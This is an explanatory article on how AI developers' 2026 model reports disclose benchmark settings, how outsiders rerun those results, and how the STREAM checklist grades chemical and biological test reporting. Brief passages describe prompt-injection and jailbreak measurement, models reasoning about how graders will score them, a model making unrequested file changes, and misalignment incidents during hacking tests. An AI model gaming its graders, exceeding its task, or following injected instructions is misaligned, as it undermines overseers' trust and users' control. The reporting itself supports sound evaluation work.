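# What AI companies disclose about how they test their models, and how outsiders try to repeat the results

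## What model reports contain and what it takes to repeat a result

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish a document with each new model, describing the model, the tests they ran on it and the results. Some call it a model card, others a system card or a technical report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed checklist for such documents, calls them all model reports.

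Many of the numbers in a model report come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare models. A run is one complete pass of a model through a benchmark. Results that a developer publishes about its own model are first-party results, and results from anyone else are third-party results. The difference matters because the developer decides what to test, how to test it and which numbers to publish.

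In a rerun, an outside party runs a benchmark for which the developer has already published a score. A replication is a rerun meant to obtain the reported result again, using the original method or a close reconstruction of it. A rerun with different instructions to the model may be a good measurement without being a replication.

### From two pages to three hundred

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper recommended that developers attach a "short (one to two page)" record to every trained model they release. The researchers worried that commercial systems failed some groups of people much more often than others, and that nobody found out until the systems were in use. One of their examples was face recognition that failed on darker-skinned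 women. The proposed card therefore breaks results down by group. Its nine headings run from the model's details and intended use to caveats and recommendations.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Models like these take one input and return one label or score, so there is little to record about how the test was run beyond the data, the metric and the threshold for a positive answer. Testing a chatbot that writes at length, searches the web and runs programs involves far more choices. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of AI evaluations and concluded that the original model card template does not fit such general-purpose models well, because it does not specify how to link each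 score to its benchmark, prompt and metric.

Other formats followed. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, traces system cards to a 2022 publication by Meta, whose researchers wanted to describe whole products, which often combine several models. Technical reports are longer accounts of a model's training and capabilities, and may include a model card as an annex. Google, OpenAI and Meta all cited the Mitchell paper in their 2023 reports. Longer documents did not always disclose more, however. According to NTIA, Meta listed the sources of the training data for its first LLaMA model with percentages, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and how the dataset was built.

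By 2026 the documents had become very long. The card that Anthropic published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages. Only about forty of those cover general capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Most of the rest cover weapons, hacking, misuse, the model's behavior when it acts on its own, and its apparent welfare.

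Developers write these reports themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues note that they typically do so on aggressive commercial schedules. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the September card in-house and brought in outside testers for some. Its figures for competitors' models generally come from those competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards. A company can therefore republish a competitor's self-reported result without anyone rerunning the test.

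### From question to percentage

Suppose a developer reports that a new model, M, scored 80.0% on a benchmark of 500 short-answer science questions. An outsider trying to reproduce this score needs to know exactly how the developer ran the test. The details they need make up the *list of replication details*.

Repeating a result requires the *exact model version*. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and some tests may have been run on an earlier checkpoint than the one on sale. Anthropic's September card states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards.

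The report also has to state the *task subset*, meaning which of the benchmark's 500 questions the developer used. Forty of them include a picture, and the developer drops those because M reads only text. The developer also runs *contamination checks*, which search M's training data for test questions or answers that M may have memorized. These checks find ten more questions to drop, leaving 450. The subset affects the score because M answers 360 questions correctly in an average run, which is 80.0% of 450 but 72.0% of 500. Real benchmarks also come in several subsets. At the same settings, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% on the Extended version of a coding benchmark called FrontierCode and 50.9% on the Main version.

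The model receives each question inside a *prompt*, the text that contains the instructions and the required answer format. The prompt may also include worked examples, and anyone repeating a test who has to guess how many were used will often be wrong. In a sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, Dhar and colleagues record fifteen examples for one factual benchmark, eight for a set of mathematics problems and none for a general knowledge test.

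The developer also sets the *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and the *sampling settings*. A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each one at random from a weighted set of candidates. The sampling settings control how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. They are one reason M can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another.

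More effort does not always mean a higher score. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort because at higher levels it made small unrequested changes to other files, which the benchmark counts as failures. Developers can also misreport the effort level. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June. The model's best result on a benchmark called Vending-Bench had come at high effort, not at maximum effort as first reported. Anyone who tried to replicate the result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

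*Token and time limits* cap how much M may write and how long it may work on a question. If M reaches a cap before answering, it gets no credit. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, as very sensitive to timeouts and computing resources. The makers of version 4.0 largely fixed this by allowing more time and computing resources.

M also works inside a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it *tools*, memory and repeated attempts. With tools such as web search, a question meant to test knowledge may instead test the ability to look things up. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools and 65.0% with them. The scaffold is separate from the test code, which sends the tasks to the model, extracts its answers and scores them. Researchers call the whole effort to get a model's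 best performance *elicitation*, which includes the prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget.

Nine of the 450 questions concern toxins. The public version of M has a safeguard classifier, a separate filter that blocks or redirects requests on sensitive subjects, but the developer tested M without it. If M gets all nine right without the filter and the filter blocks all nine, an outsider will measure 78.0% even with every other setting correct. The *active safeguards* therefore belong on the list. This situation is now common. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. For the previous pair, Anthropic reported Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each figure has a standard error of up to two points, so chance may account for some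 of the gap.

M's answers then go to a *grader*, the person, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. A simple program that compares text will reject "1/2" if the answer key has "0.5". Eighteen such rejections in a run would lower M's score by four percentage points. On harder tasks, grading errors can be subtler. When Anthropic's staff read Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, they found valid solutions that had failed because the hidden tests fitted one particular reference solution. If the grader is itself a model, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to name it and to state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human or other automatic graders.

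The last item is the *number of runs and how the developer combined them*. The developer ran M on the benchmark five times, and M got 352, 357, 360, 363 and 368 questions right. The average is 360, or 80.0%, and the best single run gives 81.8%. Suppose also that M got each of 405 questions right in at least one run. A developer who counts all of those as solved can report 90.0% from the same answers. All three are legitimate statistics, and a percentage alone does not show which one the developer used.

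### Four ways to check a result

People who speak of "verifying" a result may mean any of four activities, and these need different things from the developer.

The easiest way to repeat a result is to start from saved outputs. The developer hands over M's 2,250 answers from the five runs, and an outsider regrades them and recalculates the score. This would expose the "1/2" problem at once and requires no access to M. It cannot show that M produces such answers under the stated conditions, because the developer supplied the answers.

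To repeat a result, someone has to rerun the benchmark with the same settings, which requires access to the model and all the replication details. Even then, the scores will seldom match exactly. M's own five runs range from 78.2% to 81.8%, so a single outside run at 78.5% would be consistent with them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. Anthropic treats both differences as noise, which is plausible given the standard errors.

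An outsider can also test the same ability by another method, for instance by writing 300 new science questions. This may be the most useful check for someone who wants to know whether M is good at science, and new questions cannot have been in the training data. But if M gets only 65% of them right, the published 80.0% may still be accurate, because the new questions may be harder.

Finally, when a model produces something that can be checked on its own, such as a mathematical proof, an outsider can check it without considering how the model produced it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that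 an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number greater than zero.

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the argument. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the number theory involved and writes that it did not take him long to become convinced. Nine of them then published a shorter proof with commentary in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Will Sawin had noticed that a single well-chosen prime could do what the model had used many primes to do, and the paper's worked example uses 101. The example requires, among other things, that 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 each be the remainder when some square number is divided by 101. A reader can check this by hand. For example, 45² is 2,025, which is 20 × 101 + 5, and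 18² is 324, which is 3 × 101 + 21. The squares of 35, 44 and 29 give remainders of 13, 17 and 33.

Checking the proof doesn't require knowing the model's prompt, its computing budget or the number of attempts it made. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, OpenAI did not release the model's original output, only a rewritten summary of its reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten. The missing output doesn't make the theorem any less true. Checking a proof still takes expert labor, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that people would have been less willing to go through the details of a longer argument.

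A benchmark score such as "80.0%" summarizes what a model did on certain occasions under certain conditions, and readers can't confirm it from the number alone, as they can check a proof from its text. The unit distance result also raises questions about the model's performance that the proof can't answer. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, points out that one correct proof leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement gave neither the size of the collection nor the number of failures. It did publish a chart of how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. Outsiders could check the proof within days, but to confirm the chart they would need the models and most of the listed replication details.

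### Why developers leave details out

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests. If a developer publishes test questions with their answers, copies may end up in the training data of the next model, and the benchmark loses its value. Details of tests on biological or chemical weapons could help someone who wants to build one. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

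When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that companies need not "reveal proprietary training techniques" in them. Commercial secrecy can prevent outsiders from repeating a result even when the report is thorough, because some results depend on private versions of models, scaffolds or tests, as McCaslin and colleagues concede.

Cost limits how much testing there is to disclose. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes what it spends on running models through its own collection of benchmarks. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Every additional run, and every comparison with a different prompt or effort level, adds to the expense, so a developer may have done one run where a reader would like to see five. But the developer can report the number of runs, the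 effort level, the sampling settings and the name of the grader at no extra cost, and it is hard to see how disclosing any of these for an ordinary coding or mathematics benchmark would leak a test question or help anyone build a weapon.

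## What the 2026 reports disclose, company by company

The table below uses the list of replication details to compare five American companies whose reports look very different. For SpaceXAI, the trading name of Elon Musk's company xAI, it uses the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August. For OpenAI it uses the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and an August update on the older GPT-5.6. For Anthropic it uses the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Google entries come from documents on three Gemini models that preceded Gemini 4, and the Meta entries come from documents on Muse Spark, the predecessor of Muse Wonder. The table shows how each company reported its tests during 2026, but a company's latest card may differ, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

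"Stated" means the documents generally include the detail, "partly" means they include it for some tests or incompletely, and "absent" means they never include it. A dash means there is no finding either way, so a company with a column of dashes may have good disclosure or none.

| Detail | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | SpaceXAI: capability tests | SpaceXAI: safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
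| Exact model version | Stated | Partly | – | – | Stated | Stated |
| Task subset | Partly | – | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Contamination checks | – | Partly | – | – | Absent | Absent |
| Prompt | – | – | – | – | Absent | Partly |
| Reasoning effort | Partly | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Sampling settings | – | – | Stated | – | Absent | Absent |
| Token and time limits | – | – | – | – | Absent | Absent |
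| Scaffold and tools | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly |
| Active safeguards | Partly | Stated | – | – | Partly | Stated |
| Grader | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Number of runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |

The table omits Chinese developers, though they publish model cards too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 cards, includes those for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

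### Where the details are

The Grok 4.6 card is about forty pages long and covers 39 tests, 21 of capabilities and 18 that SpaceXAI groups under safety. For all 21 capability tests, it names the scaffold, which SpaceXAI calls a harness, and the reasoning effort. The most detailed entry is for the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model works through a client's files and produces legal documents. An outside company, Vals AI, ran this test with its own software. The card lists the six tools the model could use and the three kinds of office file it had instructions for, and states that the model had no internet access.

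Vals AI had to adapt the benchmark to its software. SpaceXAI says the changes don't affect performance but gives no measurement to support this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5%, while the other four models scored between 11.3% and 15.8%. The settings in the card don't show whether Sol is bad at legal work or something in the setup didn't suit it.

The card gives no sampling settings, error bars or number of runs for any test. SpaceXAI chose one coding benchmark, DeepSWE, because it considers the benchmark highly resistant to contamination, but it does not describe any search of its own training data. The card includes no prompts, though its reference list links to public code for several benchmarks, which might contain some of them. For one internal test, the card mentions a fixed budget of time and tokens but does not give its size.

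That test, which imitates the daily work of SpaceXAI's engineers, has 29 tasks, a number that appears only in a footnote about refusals. Grok 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.8 on it by 5.3 percentage points, or about one and a half tasks. According to the same footnote, SpaceXAI leaves out any task that a model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two and scored 52.1% on the other 27. If SpaceXAI had counted the refusals as failures, Sol would have scored 48.5%.

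Google keeps much of this information outside the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, refers readers to a separate web page for the methods. For an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* states that all Gemini scores are "pass @1", the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt, and that all runs use the default sampling settings, unless Google notes otherwise. For smaller benchmarks, Google averages over "multiple trials". That sentence doesn't give the number of trials or define a small benchmark, so an outsider would still have to guess how much of the random variation the averaging removed.

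Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash separates the scores Google computed itself from those it took from outside leaderboards. For example, Google computed the scores on Humanity's Last Exam but took those on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, from ARC Prize, the organization that maintains it. Google also names the subset of ARC-AGI-2 tasks that ARC Prize used.

*Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's October launch post, names several of the company's benchmarks and refers readers to a separate report for the details. Meta's July report on an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.1, has one appendix on test configurations and scaffolds and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals. The Grok card has no equivalent of the second appendix.

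The Muse Wonder post also includes an unusual chart that addresses a problem related to contamination, training a model for the kinds of task that appear in its benchmarks. Meta plots each model's score on tasks like those it focused on late in training against its score on tasks it did not target. A model trained only to do well on its benchmarks would score well on the first set and poorly on the second. Meta finds that Muse Wonder Full does better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. To repeat the chart, an outsider would need the list of tasks in each set and would have to trust Meta about which ones its training had targeted.

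### How rivals' scores get into the charts

Most readers compare a model's benchmark score with those of other models, so the settings used to test the other models matter just as much. The companies follow different rules for these settings.

For 15 of its 16 tests of coding, office work and engineering, SpaceXAI credits another company with running the evaluation, usually the company that made the benchmark. This means the same company tested all the models in a chart, but that company was not always independent of SpaceXAI. Cursor, for example, ran CursorBench, which draws on realistic work in its own programming software. Cursor also helped develop Grok 4.6, and SpaceXAI trained the model on anonymized data from Cursor's users. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench, the highest of the models on that chart.

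Effort levels vary within and between charts. SpaceXAI mostly ran Grok 4.6 at "high" and compared it with rivals at "max". GPT-5.6 Sol appears at max on one coding benchmark, at "xhigh" (a step above high) on another, and at high on a test of web research. On EEBench, a circuit design benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% at xhigh and 53.0% at high. Claude Fable 5 scored 54.2%, so Grok beats it only at xhigh.

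SpaceXAI's FrontierCode chart shows Fable 5 at maximum effort with 64.9%, against 61.3% for Grok 4.6. Showing a rival's score at maximum effort usually favors the rival, but the newer Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort. If the same is true of Fable 5, the chart understates its lead.

Google takes rivals' scores mainly from the rivals' own publications, at the highest effort available. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* is more generous to rivals. When Meta has both a rival's published score and a score from its own run of the rival's model, it prints the higher one. For coding and agent benchmarks, it relies mainly on published scores. This rule protects Meta from accusations that it tested competitors badly, but it also inflates their scores slightly, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. If both measure the same true score with a standard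 error of two points, the higher one will be about 1.1 points too high on average. The rule puts Meta's own model at a disadvantage, and anyone who rebuilt the chart from single runs would tend to get lower numbers for the competitors.

### Capability benchmarks and safety tests

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, and a safety test usually measures how often it does something it shouldn't. Developers have reasons to run the two at different settings. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense, but they mean that the safety scores do not cover the setting at which the model is most capable.

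In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that it ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the product's filters, and its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The older models in the new tables may also be later versions than those it originally released.

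Outsiders would struggle to rerun many of these tests. OpenAI builds its main set of test conversations to represent difficult cases from real use, and such material is hard to publish without exposing users. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, which nobody outside the company has, and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

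The way a company combines results can change how safe a model looks, and the Astra card uses two methods. To measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take over the model, OpenAI averages over individual attempts. On this measure, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, OpenAI gives an automated attacker $n$ attempts and counts a success only if the model withstands all of them. If a model withstands each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all $n$ with probability $p^n$. At $n = 100$, a rate of 96.23% per attempt becomes 2%, and 99.79% becomes 81%. Real attacks are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a reader needs to know which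 method produced a percentage.

OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for results on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It also says that half of those prompts came from an attacker model the company had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have learned to recognize that attacker's style. This precaution serves roughly the same purpose as checking a benchmark for contamination.

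The Grok 4.6 card discloses less about its safety tests than its capability tests in most respects. SpaceXAI ran nearly all of the 18 safety tests itself and names a scaffold for only four. A "separate grader model" judges whether Grok refused properly, but the card does not name that model. The card does specify whether safeguards were on. SpaceXAI measured knowledge of biology and hacking without its production filters, and refusals with them.

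The card's largest omission is the number of prompts. The share of self-harm prompts on which the model gave an unacceptable answer rose from 0.50% for Grok 4.5 to 0.84% for Grok 4.6. If the suite had 1,190 prompts, that would be six failures against ten, which could easily be chance. With ten times as many prompts, it would be 60 against 100, which would be hard to explain by chance. Without the number, a reader cannot judge whether the new model is worse. SpaceXAI also reports that Grok 4.6 scores below its safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the thresholds are in a different document.

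Some conclusions about safety are judgments that outsiders can dispute but can't confirm by rerunning a test. In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during hacking tests.

### One benchmark in three versions

Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, appears in documents from Google, SpaceXAI and Anthropic. Each company used a different version.

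In May, Google used version 2.1 of the benchmark. Google DeepMind links to the public leaderboard, filtered for Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. In August, SpaceXAI reported 26.0% for Grok 4.6 on version 3.0, which had an expanded set of tasks and was previously called FrontierBench. An organization called Harbor ran this test with the model at high effort inside Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding product. In September, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on version 4.0.

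Fable 5.1's score is more than twice Grok 4.6's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions of the test. Two older Claude models have scores on both versions, and each scored eight or nine points higher on version 4.0 with no change to the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on version 3.0, according to SpaceXAI's card, and 52.3% on version 4.0, according to Anthropic's. Fable 5 went from 34.1% to 42.0%. The looser limits in version 4.0 probably explain part of the gain, and differences in tasks or scaffolds may explain the rest. Subtracting nine points from Fable 5.1's score would not make it comparable to Grok's, since other models may have gained more or less.

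Comparing scores on version 3.0 alone is fairer, because Harbor ran all the models. On that version, Fable 5 leads Grok 4.6 by 8.1 points. That is probably too large to be noise, if the standard errors are similar to those Anthropic gives for version 4.0, which are two points or less. But Fable 5 ran at max effort and Grok at high. SpaceXAI's card mentions that rival models used their own companies' scaffolds on several other benchmarks, but for Terminal-Bench it mentions only Grok's scaffold. The chart also labels Fable 5 "with fallback". Anthropic's June card describes a safeguard that hands certain requests to an Opus model, so some of Fable 5's 34.1% may have come from another model. SpaceXAI's card does not give the number of tasks affected, the time limits or the number of runs.

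A related concern is that Meta may have raised the resource limits for its Terminal-Bench run. Addy Osmani reported this concern from online commenters in a post about Muse Spark 1.1 on his personal website. The claim is second-hand and may be wrong, but Meta could settle it by publishing the limits it used.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists many companies' models on the same three benchmarks, which avoids the problem of mismatched versions. But the oldest benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, no longer separates some of these models. Five entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October and November 2026 all scored 98.5%.

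### Whether longer reports contain more detail

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems in September, counts about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. It gives an average of about 30,700 words for the system cards, with Anthropic's the longest. The average across all 22 documents is only about 21,600 words, so the higher figure presumably leaves out the shorter model cards. If so, it covers at most fifteen documents.

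Campsie and colleagues found that the cards' added length did not make models easier to compare. Some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety or the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. When two companies use the same benchmark, they often run it with a different effort level, subset or scaffold.

According to its table of contents, Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 spends about eleven pages on general capabilities but less than one on the settings for those benchmarks. The appendix on test configurations and scaffolds begins on page 111, as does the next appendix. Pages 94 to 99 cover the model's views on its own training and deployment, which Meta gathered partly through interviews. Anthropic's June card is 319 pages long, yet it was published with the wrong effort level for one result. The Grok card is about an eighth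 as long and gives the scaffold and effort level for every capability test.

Long reports are long mainly because they cover more subjects. This may make them valuable, since a reader worried about biological weapons or deceptive behavior needs those chapters. Replication details take up little room. A developer could probably fit every item on the list, with a link to the prompts, into forty words per benchmark, or 840 words for the 21 capability tests in the Grok card. Adding that many words to the Astra card, which Free Systems puts at about 28,000 words, would make it about 3% longer.

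### Corrections after publication

Test settings are easy to get wrong, so it matters whether a company records its changes. In June, Anthropic corrected the setting for its Vending-Bench result from max effort to high effort, and its changelog gives both. This is useful because anyone who had already run the test at max effort and got a worse result than expected could see why.

The same list corrects three parts of the card where Anthropic had labeled figures "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The two products have different safeguards, so an outsider working from the first version might have tried to match a figure with the wrong product, or concluded that only people with access to Mythos could check it.

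Other companies reveal less about what they changed. SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after its release and listed corrected results for four tests. Three were safety tests, and the fourth was the Legal Agent Benchmark, on which Grok 4.6 has the highest score in the chart. The changelog omits the old numbers, so a reader with only the revised card cannot tell whether Grok led before the correction, or whether the safety results got better or worse. SpaceXAI also switched one internal coding test to a harder set of tasks, so its old and new scores are not directly comparable.

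OpenAI changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 19 days after publishing them. In the changelog, OpenAI attributes the change to a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests, but it doesn't name the setting or give the earlier scores. OpenAI also removed a chart from the section on how often the model reasons about how its graders will score it, because the company thought the chart was confusing. Google DeepMind's catalog, *Model cards*, shows a single date for each recent card, always labeled "Updated", so readers can't tell from the catalog alone whether a card is new or revised.

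All three changelogs, from Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI, record at least one wrong result or setting within three weeks of publication. Three cards are too few to estimate an error rate, and these companies deserve some credit for admitting mistakes. Cards without a changelog probably contain at least as many mistakes.

### Late, thin and missing reports

Some reports come out after the model does. Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and said publicly that it had tested the model extensively before release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which describes that testing, is dated April 28. For twenty days, people could use the model without being able to read the full evidence behind the decision to release it. Google did better with Gemini 4 Argon, as its catalog entry for the model card is dated October 13, the same day ARC Prize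 listed the model's scores.

Other reports are only partial. When Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, it reported only a "targeted subset" of the earlier safety tests, those it thought most relevant. This avoids repeating work, but readers have to assume that the other earlier results still hold for a version designed to behave differently.

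xAI has the most uneven record of the five. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 with no system card at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Campsie and colleagues describe the Grok 4.6 card as the first extensive documentation for any Grok model. That depends on what counts as extensive, because SpaceXAI had already published a card for Grok 4.5 that set out to describe the model's strengths and limitations in "quantitative and objective terms". Reports about the launch of Grok 4.6 also conflict. The trade publication Forkast complained of the "continued absence of a formal model card", yet the card has the same date, August 12, as the launch announcement, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). The card may have appeared some hours after the announcement, or Forkast may have missed it.

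## Expert reviews that score reports against a checklist

A published checklist sets in advance which details reviewers should look for when comparing model reports and how strictly to judge them. Several people can then grade the same report and compare their answers. One of the most detailed checklists is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025.

### What STREAM asks for

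The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out red teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, and uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Eight people wrote it, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

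| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has a dangerous ability, or lacks it |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which exact version of the model the company tested |
| Model performance | 3 | How many runs the company did, and how uncertain the score is |
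| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts do on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the company's conclusion |

Some of the criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Three apply when people grade the answers, and three others when a model does. Three apply when the company compares the model with humans, and two others when it doesn't. A test with one kind of grader and a human comparison can therefore be scored on at most 23 criteria.

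Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a stricter requirement, which earns a full point. For example, a company meets the minimum for the criterion on the number of questions by writing that the model answered 100 questions. If those came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original test and an explanation of how the company picked the 100, because a score on randomly chosen questions means something different from a score on the hardest ones.

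The criterion on interpreting scores works the same way. To meet the minimum, a company must state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability or lacks it. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges and say whether it chose them before running the test. The timing matters because a company that has already seen the score can set its danger threshold just above it.

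McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% could mean that the model has that skill or that it is only good at multiple-choice questions, so the company would need to test further.

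STREAM counts only what the company writes in the model report. If a benchmark's paper gives the scores of human experts, the company gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its report. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out within about ten weeks, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

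For most tests, two of the three researchers worked through the criteria separately, noting the passages that counted for or against each one and writing a short reason for each grade. Only one of them did this for Gemini, because they were short of time. All three then met to discuss every grade, and settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote. Finally, they sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

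All three also helped write STREAM, so they know what each criterion is supposed to mean. Someone working only from the published text might grade differently. While drafting the standard, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a near-final version, and used the results to clarify the wording. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could still disagree with some of their grades. Under STREAM, companies that use human graders should state how often those graders agreed, but the main text of Reed and colleagues' paper gives no such figure for their own grading.

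The researchers first counted a criterion as met if any test in any of the three reports met it. On that generous count, the companies fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven at all.

Scores for individual tests were much lower. Google met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to a test, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat. These counts include criteria that earned only half credit.

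The rule about a single document is probably not the main reason for Google's low count, although it can lower a company's score and Google often spreads its methods over several documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also reviewed Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes some details of the hacking tests from a technical report and details of the deception tests from a research paper, but cites only the model card for the chemical and biological tests.

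Companies reported different things even when they used the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

Gemini's results look much stronger when expert scores are included. Google compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed on each test. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The revised chart therefore suggests that the model answers such questions about as well as specialists, while the original showed only a modest improvement over the previous model. One of the added comparisons favors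 Gemini, though, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven unmet criteria. None of the companies printed an example question from any of its tests. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and those abilities imply very different levels of danger.

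No company stated which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how it would reach a conclusion if some scores were above their thresholds and others below. Without that explanation, it could explain away a worrying score by pointing to a reassuring one. Reed and colleagues would accept a published outline of the evidence that would raise the company's estimate of the risk. They don't ask for binding rules, and the company could revise the outline later.

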